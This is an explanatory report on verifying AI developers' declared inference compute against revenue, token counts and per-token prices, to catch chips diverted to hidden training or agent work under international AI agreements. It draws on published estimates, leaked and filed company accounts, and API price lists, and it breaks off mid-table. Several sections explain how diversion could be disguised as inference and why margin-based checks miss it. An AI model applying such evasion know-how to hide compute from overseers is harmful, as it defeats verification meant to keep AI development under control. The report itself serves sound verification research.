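# Checking an AI developer's declared inference compute against its revenue, token volumes and prices

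## What the check compares and why anyone would make it

An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses its chips for two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output is good enough. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question. Many chips can do both, and a developer can switch them between the two with little outward sign.

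Suppose a developer reports to a regulator, or to inspectors under an international agreement, that 5,000 of its chips serve customers. An outsider can estimate how many chips the business needs from what customers pay and how much text they send and receive, an amount the developer counts and sometimes publishes. This estimate is the implied serving compute. The capacity the developer reports is its declared serving compute, where "serving" covers all outside users, whether or not they pay. The gap is declared minus implied. The hope is that a large gap would reveal diversion, meaning that the developer has used chips it declared as serving customers for undeclared work.

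The question comes up because several ideas for limiting AI development would let commercial serving continue. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, treats switching chips off while rival inspectors watch as a last resort, since it would end the economic benefits of inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a milder option, which is to connect the chips with low-bandwidth cables so that, with 2025 algorithms, they can run models but not train them. It leaves open how hard it would be to monitor inference itself. Under such rules, serving customers would be permitted, so a developer hiding other work would have good reason to declare it as inference.

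### Tokens, chips and chip-hours

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word article comes to about 2,000 tokens. Input tokens are what the model reads, including the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what it writes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguish "prefilling", which processes the input and depends mostly on the chip's arithmetic speed, from "decoding", which generates the output and depends more on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory. Cached tokens are input whose earlier processing the developer has stored and can reuse, as when a customer asks ten questions about one long contract. They take much less chip time than fresh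 input. A total that combines all three kinds of token is therefore a poor guide to the number of chips used.

Developers use chips from several makers, and these differ in speed, so a plain count of chips is a poor measure of compute. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, converts the chips into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database lists Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

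H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but serving a model also depends on memory, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ a good deal in the traffic they can carry. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times.

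A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the industry's standard billing metric. According to Epoch AI, the rental price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024.

### Two ways to count the chips

The calculation by money starts from revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so one minus the gross margin is the share that serving eats up. Dividing that cost by the price of running one chip for the whole period gives a number of chips:

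> implied chips = revenue × (1 − gross margin) ÷ (chip-hour price × hours)

A hypothetical developer with revenue of $120 million a year and a gross margin of 40% has direct costs of $72 million. A chip rented at $2 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year costs $17,520, so $72 million pays for about 4,110 chips. This assumes that the entire direct cost is chip rental. If part of it goes on payment fees or customer support, the developer is renting fewer chips.

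Epoch AI does the same division with real figures. It estimates that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on cloud computing at the end of 2024, at a price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour, which gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000. That spending covered research and training as well as serving customers, so the result is the size of the whole fleet. Estimating the share that served customers requires the gross margin, which an outsider usually knows less well than the revenue.

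The calculation by volume leaves money out:

> implied chips = tokens per second ÷ (tokens per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the share of the chip's available speed that does useful work, averaged over busy and quiet hours. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical proposal for catching undeclared workloads, offers a realistic chip speed. Its storage estimate assumes 2,000 tokens per second per chip, and it cites a reported figure of about 14,800 per second for an eight-chip server at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or 1,850 per chip. If the invented developer's chips can each process 2,000 tokens per second and run at 50% utilisation, each delivers 1,000 per second on average. Processing 3.5 million tokens per second, about 300 billion a day, then takes 3,500 chips.

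Revenue leaves 890 of the developer's 5,000 declared chips unaccounted for, and token volume leaves 1,500. These gaps differ by about 600 chips even though the example involves no deception. Small changes to the inputs shift the gaps much more. At 35% utilisation, the traffic needs exactly 5,000 chips and the volume gap disappears. At a 60% gross margin, the revenue pays for only 2,740 chips and the revenue gap grows to 2,260. An outsider who has to guess the margin or the utilisation could easily be off by that much.

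### What can fill the gap

Measurement error always affects the comparison between declared compute and the compute implied by revenue. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation can lie anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The revenue and the chips must also belong to the same activity, and bookkeeping can make them hard to match. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Anthropic books all of the revenue from those sales and pays for the chips. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the chips, so part of its income came from machines that would not appear in a declaration of its own fleet. That income would inflate the implied compute and make any excess of declared over implied compute look smaller than it was. Epoch AI reckons that its estimates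 of the two developers' compute could shift by 10 to 25% depending on how it treats these arrangements.

A developer needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so if peak traffic is twice the average, half of the fleet's capacity goes unused over the day. The developer pays rent on idle chips too, so the calculation by money includes this spare capacity if the developer books that rent as a cost of serving. The calculation by volume includes it only through the assumed utilisation.

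Free users generate tokens but no revenue. They are outside users, so the chips that serve them count as serving compute. A token count that covers free use will include this compute, but the revenue-based calculation will leave it out if the company books the cost of free use under another heading, such as marketing, instead of charging it against gross margin.

Internal use is harder to classify. A developer's own engineers use its models to write code and test products, perhaps often on the same servers that handle customers' requests. This work does not serve outside users, so it should not be counted in declared serving compute, but a company that never separated it from customer use could include it without meaning to deceive anyone.

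That leaves diversion, which the rules of the declaration separate from internal use. Running a thousand copies of a model to work on the next model is internal use if the developer declared the chips for that purpose, but diversion if it declared them as serving customers, even though the computation is identical.

The gap can also be negative, meaning that customers appear to need more chips than the developer has declared. Most likely the chips are faster than the outsider assumed, though some customers' requests may run on undeclared chips. Even when the gap is zero, the developer could be using some of its declared chips for something else, if it serves customers more efficiently than outsiders think possible.

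The size of real fleets makes the check harder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Baker and colleagues want rules to cover only large-scale AI work, and they set the threshold at thousands of high-end chips used over multiple months. One per cent of OpenAI's estimated fleet is about 17,000 H100-equivalents, well over that threshold, so deciding how large a gap must be to count as evidence needs its own statistical treatment.

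### Why the label "inference" could hide agent development

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. To train one, a developer typically has the model attempt many tasks, grades the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Only the adjustment is training in the narrow sense, since the attempts and most of the testing are inference. Once an agent is good enough to do research itself, that work is also inference, apart from any training experiments it launches. Baker and colleagues write that producing synthetic data, the text that models write for other models to learn from, is inference too and may be a growing part of training. This is one reason they consider the division between training and inference too coarse for verifying most rules.

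Much of the technical work on monitoring nonetheless tries to make that division. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracks the rhythm of training steps in simulated power readings and detects at least 96% of unconcealed training runs declared as inference. But chips that only run agents would presumably show no such rhythm. The low-bandwidth cables in the draft agreement are designed to allow text inference. Baker and colleagues point out that testing a developer's public products cannot reveal large non-public deployments, such as unsafe research and development. Scher and Thiergart name AI development and cyber operations as two key uses of advanced AI that may be difficult to detect.

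The main attraction of comparing declared inference compute with sales and traffic is that they give evidence of who the computation is for. A chip running an agent for the developer's own researchers may give the same power reading as one running an agent for a paying customer, but only the customer gets an invoice. The comparison is also cheap and requires no access to weights or code, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be among a government's most sensitive information in some of the futures where states would need verification.

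### Where the check stands among verification proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, describes ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own misuse. One of them, financial intelligence, covers a suspect's purchases (large orders of AI hardware, payments to chip makers) but not its sales. The commercial check is more like a precedent the survey gives for energy monitoring. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and used the discrepancies to suggest that the official figures were too high. Both checks compare a declared quantity with something that ought to move with it.

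Later work calls the general idea compute accounting. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) states that the verified workloads must add up to the data centres' total capacity. Such totals rarely match exactly, even for honest operators. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10^25 operations that actually used 1.5 × 10^25, because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory.

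Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses are accurate and within the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses may be hidden work on known clusters or work on clusters that nobody has declared. Diversion involves both tasks, since the developer has falsely declared what its chips do and is also doing undeclared work on a known cluster. The commercial check can help somewhat with diversion, but it is close to useless against a secret data centre, because undeclared chips never enter the comparison unless they serve customers and push the gap below zero.

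One of the accounting formulas in the same report closely resembles the calculation by volume. It divides the arithmetic operations in the declared workloads by the product of utilisation and the operations a chip can perform in an hour, to get the chip-hours those workloads account for. The verifier deliberately assumes a high utilisation, so that an unusually efficient operator cannot gain hidden capacity. This causes false alarms, since an honest operator with mediocre software will be unable to account for all its chips. Anyone who uses tokens instead of operations faces the same trade-off with weaker inputs, because a published token count is unverified, whereas Baker and colleagues want the declared operations verified, for example by re-running parts of the work on trusted machines.

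They do list financial audits and "sanity checks" among their methods. An audit would test whether an organisation's cash flows add up, and a sanity check would test whether its claimed activities make sense for it (their example is a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations). They class both as supplementary methods, which they judge to be either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent. The commercial comparison seems to belong in that group too.

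The proposals most similar to this check come from export control. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend comparing a buyer's declared use of chips with its known line of business, and auditing how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to their customers. They rate the comparison's effectiveness as low and the audit's as medium, though the audit is also more invasive.

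No published proposal appears to compare a developer's revenue and token counts with the chips it declares as serving customers. Anyone making that comparison has to combine two bodies of work that were done for other purposes. Business estimates like Epoch AI's supply the prices, spending and chip fleet sizes. Verification research supplies the principle that declared uses should add up to the whole fleet, and the practice of asking how an operator would cheat.

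## Company accounts: from revenue to serving cost to chips

Calculating inference compute from revenue requires a gross margin. The most detailed public attempt to estimate one for a leading developer is the Epoch AI article *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), which examines whether OpenAI earned back what it spent on GPT-5, its main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. Because outsiders have financial figures only for the company as a whole, the article covers everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including access to older models.

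OpenAI's monthly revenue first exceeded $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew exponentially in between, it averaged about $1.5 billion a month and totaled about $6 billion over the whole period.

For the cost of inference, Sevilla and colleagues started from the full year. OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion in 2025, and press reports gave it a gross margin of 33% after paying for inference compute. The other 67% of revenue, about $8.8 billion, went on running models for paying and free users alike. They then assumed that inference costs moved in step with revenue. The GPT-5 period brought in $6.1 billion of the year's revenue, so it gets the same share of the cost:

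> inference cost = $8.8 billion × (6.1 ÷ 13.1) ≈ $4.1 billion

Another $0.2 billion for servers and networking equipment brings the total to $4.3 billion, which the article rounds to $4 billion. That gives a gross margin of about 30%, with a 90% interval of 25% to 45%.

These figures revise the January 28, 2026 version, which gave an inference cost of $3.2 billion and a margin of 48%. Sevilla and colleagues raised the cost in March, citing new information and feedback from people familiar with the matter. The original 48% margin lies outside the 90% interval for the revised margin.

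They also left out the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, its largest cloud supplier and a major shareholder. Accounting rules would normally count that payment as a direct cost. Leaving it out is right for counting chips, because the payment doesn't rent any. An outsider who started from a margin that included it would mistake about $2.6 billion of the 2025 total for spending on chips and overcount them by some 150,000.

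### From $8.8 billion to a number of chips

A chip rented all year costs $17,520 at $2.00 an hour and $11,388 at $1.30. OpenAI's $8.8 billion pays for an average of about 500,000 H100-equivalents at $2.00, or 770,000 at $1.30. The $2.00 price is close to Epoch AI's figures for 2024, while $1.30 is an assumption that allows for discounts on long contracts and for newer chips that do more arithmetic per dollar.

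OpenAI's cloud spending suggests the higher price is closer. Epoch AI puts that spending at $16.3 billion in 2025, for a fleet that grew during the year from about 384,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000, and the price was $2.07 per chip-hour. If it grew in a straight line, it averaged 1.06 million, and the price was $1.75. Those prices would put the average serving fleet between 485,000 and 575,000, though the fleet estimates are uncertain by a quarter or more.

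A yearly average also doesn't show growth during the year. The $4.1 billion for the GPT-5 period covers 127 days, which at $2.00 an hour pays for about 670,000 chips, a third more than the yearly average. A truthful declaration for December 31 would probably be higher still, and growth alone would explain the large gap between it and the yearly average. The January estimate for the same four months was $3.2 billion, or about 525,000 chips, so the revision added almost 150,000.

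### Why the margin returns the company's own figure

There is a more basic problem with this method, and better data on prices or dates would not cure it. A company works out its gross margin by subtracting the cost of serving from its revenue, so it has already decided which of its costs count as serving. Call the revenue R and the serving cost that the company books C. The margin m is then (R − C) ÷ R, and the first step of the calculation by money becomes:

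> R × (1 − m) = R × (C ÷ R) = C

Revenue cancels out of the calculation, leaving the outsider with the serving cost the company booked. Dividing that cost by the price of a chip gives the number of chips the company says it uses for serving. If the company's accounts and its declaration use the same split between serving and other uses, the two figures will match whether or not the split is true.

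Suppose the invented developer, with revenue of $120 million and 5,000 declared chips at $17,520 each, uses 4,000 of the chips to serve customers and 1,000 to run undeclared agents. Accurate accounts would show a serving cost of $70.1 million and a margin of 42%. If the developer instead books all 5,000 chips as serving, the cost rises to $87.6 million and the margin falls to 27%. An outsider who puts 27% into the formula gets exactly the declared 5,000 chips.

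An outsider would need a firm idea of what the margin should have been to judge 27% too low. Diverting a fifth of the fleet changed the margin by about 15 points, which is less than the 20-point width of the interval that Sevilla and colleagues give for OpenAI. They compare OpenAI's margin with the margin of around 40% that Anthropic projected for 2025. A developer with more free users or lower prices than its rivals could honestly report 27%.

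A verifier can still use accounts to catch a developer that gives investors the true serving cost and the verifier an inflated one. If the developer gives both the inflated figure, every dollar of hidden work booked as serving lowers its gross margin, which investors watch closely, and in audited accounts it also has to get the false entry past its auditor. This probably discourages a company about to sell shares, but it would matter much less to a private company or to one whose own government wanted the work hidden.

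The usual incentive is to understate serving costs. A developer that wants to look profitable has reason to book ambiguous costs as research or marketing instead of serving. The accounts then imply too few serving chips, so the declared inference compute exceeds what they imply even if no compute was diverted.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts and its cloud bill

A supplier's record of what it charged doesn't depend directly on how the customer classifies its costs. Two leaks about OpenAI, both published by the technology writer Ed Zitron, make it possible to compare a supplier's record with the customer's own accounts.

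The first leak concerned Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* (Zitron) put OpenAI's inference spending there at $3.77 billion in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The second leak was of OpenAI's audited accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gave 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and a "cost of revenue" of $7.5 billion, which makes the gross margin 43%. The Financial Times verified the documents. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026).

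The first leak led to an estimate of OpenAI's 2024 revenue that was a third too low. It showed that Microsoft, which was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, received $493.8 million for that year. Zitron divided this by 0.2 to get revenue of at least $2.47 billion, but could not reconcile that with the $3.7 billion reported in the press. The audited accounts later gave $3.7 billion. Microsoft also owed OpenAI money for its own sales of OpenAI's models. If Microsoft deducted that money before collecting its share, its receipts would be less than 20% of OpenAI's revenue, but nothing published confirms that it did.

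The conflict over inference costs is harder to resolve and is more directly relevant to diversion. The audited accounts divide OpenAI's 2025 payments to Microsoft by purpose: $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, $527 million for sales and marketing, and $42 million for administration. Everything except research and development comes to $6.62 billion for the whole year, yet the Azure inference bill had reached $8.67 billion by the end of September. If both sets of documents are accurate and cover the same charges, OpenAI booked at least $2 billion of Azure inference as research and development. The amount would be higher still, because the inference figure excludes the last quarter and the cost of revenue may include Microsoft's 20% share.

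Late payment does not explain the difference, because Zitron's figures assign each charge to the quarter in which it arose. The two documents might treat discounts or credits differently. The simplest explanation, and an innocent one, is that OpenAI also runs inference on Azure for research, such as when it generates practice attempts for an agent in training or tests a new model. Zitron thought the $10.59 billion was most likely the cost of training, and some of it may well have paid for this kind of work.

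Using the Azure bill as the cost of serving customers would therefore probably overstate that cost. Using the cost of revenue also has problems. For 2024, Epoch AI used documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which put inference at $1.8 billion, and considered the resulting margin of about 50% plausible. The audited cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, which gives a margin of 28%. Subtracting Microsoft's 20% share of revenue from that cost leaves $1.91 billion, close to the investor figure. The same subtraction for 2025 leaves $4.9 billion, not far from the $4.5 billion that the technology news site The Information reported as the cost of serving paying users alone.

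So the cost of revenue may consist mostly of inference for paying users plus Microsoft's share, with compute for free users booked elsewhere. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI booked that compute under sales and marketing in the first half of 2025. The $527 million that Microsoft charged under that heading is too little to cover it, unless OpenAI served free users mostly on other companies' chips or booked their compute under another heading.

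The table converts the rival figures for 2025 into average numbers of chips.

| Cost figure for OpenAI in 2025 | Amount | H100-equivalents at $2.00 an hour | H100-equivalents at $1.30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users (The Information) | $4.5 billion | 257,000 | 395,000 |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts (Zitron) | $7.5 billion | 428,000 | 659,000 |
| Inference for all users (Sevilla and colleagues) | $8.8 billion | 502,000 | 773,000 |
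| Inference on Azure, January to September only (Zitron) | $8.67 billion | 662,000 | 1,018,000 |

At either price, the highest count is about 2.6 times the lowest. Only the third row is meant to measure the compute needed for this check, which is the compute used to serve all outside users and nobody else. That row depends on a reported margin.

### Gross and net booking of sales through cloud partners

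Companies can count revenue from the same sale in different ways. Anthropic uses gross booking when a cloud partner sells its model, Claude, so it counts the full sale as revenue and the chips and the partner's share as expenses. Before 2026, OpenAI used net booking, counting only its own 20% share of Microsoft's sales as revenue.

Suppose a customer spends $100 through a cloud partner and the chips cost $50. Anthropic reportedly gives its partners about half of the gross margin on such sales, so its books would show $100 of revenue, $50 of compute and a $25 commission. For the same sale, OpenAI's books would show $20 of revenue and no cost. With a margin of 50%, the formula returns $50 for Anthropic, which is correct, and $10 for OpenAI, which paid for no chips. If Anthropic counted the commission as a direct cost, its margin on the sale would be 25% and the formula would return $75, which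 is 50% more than the chips cost.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's sales through partners came to roughly $1 billion in 2025, a little over a fifth of its revenue, and that Anthropic paid those partners $360 million in commissions. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the share has since passed 40%, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it earns through each partner or what it pays each one. An outsider who wants to remove the commissions therefore has to guess their size.

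For a large developer, the choice of accounting method can change the estimate substantially. Suppose cloud partners sell $20 billion of its models in a year and the developer books the whole amount. At OpenAI's reported 2025 margin of 33% and $2.00 an hour, that revenue corresponds to about 765,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.5 times OpenAI's average serving fleet in 2025 on the same assumptions. If the developer booked only a 20% share, the same sales would correspond to about 153,000.

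Annualised figures scale recent revenue up to twelve months, so they can differ widely from actual revenue for the year. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion, but its actual revenue for the year was $13.07 billion. The annualised figure suits a declaration for the end of December, but using it instead of actual revenue to check a yearly average would overstate revenue by more than 50%. Zitron complains that OpenAI has never explained how it calculates the annualised figure.

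### Anthropic's share prospectus

A company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filings contain the company's first audited annual accounts available to outsiders, but the 2026 quarterly results are unaudited.

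Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, and the expense for "compute and infrastructure" was $9.863 billion, or 58% of revenue. That expense covers both research and serving customers, without separating the two. The remaining 42% of revenue is therefore not a gross margin, although it is close to the 40% gross margin that Anthropic projected for 2025. For the same reason, the expense is not enough to estimate how many chips served customers.

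The estimated margin and chip count depend heavily on the missing split between research and inference. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so inference took about 40% of the total. If that share still held in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.9 billion on serving, its margin was 77%, and the money would have rented about 890,000 H100-equivalents at $2.00 an hour. If serving took 80%, the margin was 53% and the number of chips was nearly 1.8 million. Both cases fit the published totals. Using the 2025 share also makes the check circular again, because Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion by multiplying $4.5 billion of revenue by one minus a reported 40% margin.

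The total does at least set an upper limit on serving compute. If the company had spent all $9.863 billion on serving, it could have rented about 2.2 million H100-equivalents for the quarter at $2.00 an hour each. A declaration of four million serving chips would therefore need explaining, but this check would not catch a false declaration of 1.5 million.

Even the upper limit depends on a price that varied widely within the quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5 billion of compute came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. That is about half of the quarter's compute expense. If the long-term half cost $2.00 an hour and the short-term half $3.00, the company would have rented 1.86 million chips for the same money instead of 2.2 million.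 The filing does not give the actual difference in price.

Compute expense also tracks chip deliveries more closely than it tracks customer traffic. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and, until recently, mostly recorded the expense as the capacity became available. They compare this to an airline that pays for leased aircraft from the day they arrive, whether or not the seats are full.

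The effect shows up in the quarterly results. Anthropic's compute expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Strauss and O'Reilly report a 64% rise between the first two quarters, which implies about $3.4 billion in the first and $5.6 billion in the second. As a share of revenue, compute therefore fell from 72% to 48%, then rose to 58%. The share probably fell because revenue grew faster than the supply of chips on order, then rose because Anthropic rented more at short notice. If these figures were read as serving costs, they would instead suggest that Anthropic became much more efficient in the spring and lost part of the gain by autumn.

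Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, quotes a related warning to investors. Anthropic's revenue depends mainly on customer usage, while its compute commitments generally run for several years. If demand fell short, it would have more serving capacity than its revenue could account for. A verifier would see this excess as a positive gap and could not distinguish it from diversion using the accounts alone.

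A developer's reported expenses also depend on the form of its contracts. Anthropic used to buy computing mainly as a service, but it is increasingly leasing the machines, including through $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat such leases more like investments and spread the cost over time. Two developers with identical chips could therefore report different expenses in the same quarter, and dividing either figure by a market rental price would give the wrong number of chips.

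Suppliers' filings can confirm part of the spending. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, collects what other companies disclosed about Anthropic before Anthropic made any public filings. For example, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, a full quarter costs $3.75 billion, more than a third of Anthropic's third-quarter compute expense. Outsiders can learn from such documents that the capacity exists and roughly what it costs, but not what Anthropic ran on it.

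### Zhipu and MiniMax

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses do separate the two kinds of compute. Epoch AI extracted the figures below from these prospectuses. The last column, added here, shows inference as a share of revenue.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Research compute | Inference compute | Inference as a share of revenue |
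|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | 72% |
| Zhipu, January to June 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | 33% |

At $2.00 an hour, MiniMax's inference spending would have been enough to rent about 2,900 H100-equivalents and Zhipu's about 1,000, though prices in China may differ. If compute is counted as the only direct cost, MiniMax's margin is 28% and Zhipu's is 67%. These margins are so far apart that an outsider can hardly say what would be normal for a third company in the same business. Part of the difference may come from what the two companies sell, since a model that a customer installs on its own machines earns revenue without using the developer's chips.

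The figures suggest that accounts might reveal diversion when a developer spends far more on research compute than on inference. Zhipu spent about twenty times as much on research compute as on inference. If it had passed off 5% of its research compute as serving, its inference expense would have doubled and its margin would have fallen from 67% to 33%. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research compute and $8.8 billion on inference. Counting 5% of that research compute as inference would have raised its inference expense by 5% and lowered its margin by about three points, which nobody outside the company would notice. The margin check is therefore most sensitive for developers with few customers and least sensitive for those with the largest fleets.

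### The need for an independent cost per token

Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to require AI developers to report how many tokens they produce, the average price they receive per token and the average cost of producing one, under common definitions. Oil and gas producers must already report the equivalent figures for their output, also under common definitions. Anthropic's filing gives none of these token figures. It also omits how much of the computing capacity under contract has been delivered or is in use.

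Token volumes would make the second calculation possible, which doesn't use money. A reported cost per token would be of limited help. A company would presumably calculate it by dividing its serving cost by its tokens, so multiplying the two would only give an outsider the cost the company booked. Chips diverted to hidden work would make each token look more expensive. Common definitions would allow comparisons between developers, and a cost far above everyone else's would be a reason to ask questions, as long as the models were similar enough to compare.

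An independent figure has to be calculated from how many tokens a chip can process in an hour with a given model and what that hour costs. Anyone can measure this for a model with public weights by renting the chips and running it. Outsiders cannot do the same with GPT-5 or Claude, because the developers keep the weights secret. The nearest public evidence for those models is the price customers pay per token.

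## Prices per token: list price, price paid and cost

Dividing a developer's revenue by its price per token gives the number of tokens it sold, which the calculation by volume can then turn into chips. The right price to use is the realised price, which is the revenue the developer actually receives per million tokens after discounts and free use:

> millions of tokens = revenue ÷ realised price

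A developer that earns $100 million from 50 trillion tokens has a realised price of $2 per million tokens. An outsider who doesn't know the token count has to estimate that price from the published price list and guesses about what customers buy.

List prices apply to the API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Those companies pay by the token. The table shows standard prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing* page in late November 2026 and from OpenAI's price list in late September.

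| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

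### Why the list price is the wrong divisor

The choice of model affects the price per token most. GPT-6 Astra's price per token is a hundred times GPT-6 Luna's, and Fable 5.2's is eighty times Haiku 5.5's. An outsider who knows only a developer's total revenue therefore can't tell whether it sold a small number of expensive tokens or a large number of cheap ones.

Output tokens are priced at five times the rate of fresh input tokens for every model in the table. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a research note for investors, attributes such differences to the physical constraints of serving the models rather than to the developer's choice of profit margin. At Opus 5.5 prices, $1 billion buys 83 trillion tokens if half are output and half are fresh input, but 240 trillion if only 1% are output.

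Cached input is cheaper still. OpenAI charges a tenth of the ordinary input price for it. Anthropic charges a tenth for most models, a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth for Fable 5.2. Both companies charge 1.25 times the ordinary price to store the input, though Anthropic charges twice the ordinary price to keep it for an hour. Caching matters most for agents, which typically send their whole history back to the model at every step.

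Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost $0.50 without caching, or about $0.35 if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. The customer also pays $0.08 for running the session, so almost a fifth of the bill with caching is not for tokens. Anthropic also charges $10 per thousand web searches, which adds revenue that doesn't come from tokens.

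Both companies halve their prices for batch work, which customers send in bulk and collect later. The developer can presumably run much of it in quiet hours on chips that would otherwise sit idle, so batch tokens may require few extra chips. In fast mode, customers pay double for quicker answers. A dollar of fast-mode revenue represents half as many tokens as a dollar at the standard price, but each token probably takes more chip time because a chip that has to answer quickly can serve fewer customers at once.

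Large customers often pay less than any published rate. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case and doesn't publish them. A cloud partner's billing records might not show how many tokens a customer used. When Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's marketplace, it calculates the price of the customer's usage, subtracts any negotiated discount, and reports the result to Amazon in units worth one cent each. A customer with a 30% discount therefore appears to have bought 30% fewer units than one who paid full price for the same usage.

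Temporary offers and credits also complicate price comparisons. Anthropic's rate card excludes promotional prices from its list prices, while OpenAI's *Pricing* page in September showed GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional $4 for input and $20 for output. Anthropic also gives new API users free credits.

The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones, so its token count could rise by about that much as customers switch models, even if they send no more text.

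### One billion dollars of revenue

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion in a year from its API at Anthropic's late-November prices, and nine out of ten tokens are input. If all customers use Opus 5.5 at the standard rate, the average price is $5.60 per million tokens (0.9 × $4 + 0.1 × $20), so $1 billion buys 179 trillion tokens.

The next calculation adds four changes, one at a time: 80% of the input comes from the cache, a fifth of the traffic moves to batch processing, half of all tokens move to Haiku 5.5, and customers negotiate an average of 20% off everything. These figures are guesses, and the calculation ignores the surcharge for storing input in the cache.

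The table converts token counts into chip counts in two ways. The "equal chip time" column assumes that every chip processes an average of 1,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier example, regardless of the kind of token. The "chip time follows price" column assumes that a token's chip time is proportional to its standard price, so a cached Opus token takes a twentieth of the chip time of a fresh one.

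| Traffic | Average price per million | Tokens | Chips, equal chip time | Chips, chip time follows price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Opus 5.5 at standard rates | $5.60 | 179 trillion | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| 80% of input from the cache | $2.86 | 349 trillion | 11,100 | 5,700 |
| A fifth of traffic in batches | $2.58 | 388 trillion | 12,300 | 6,300 |
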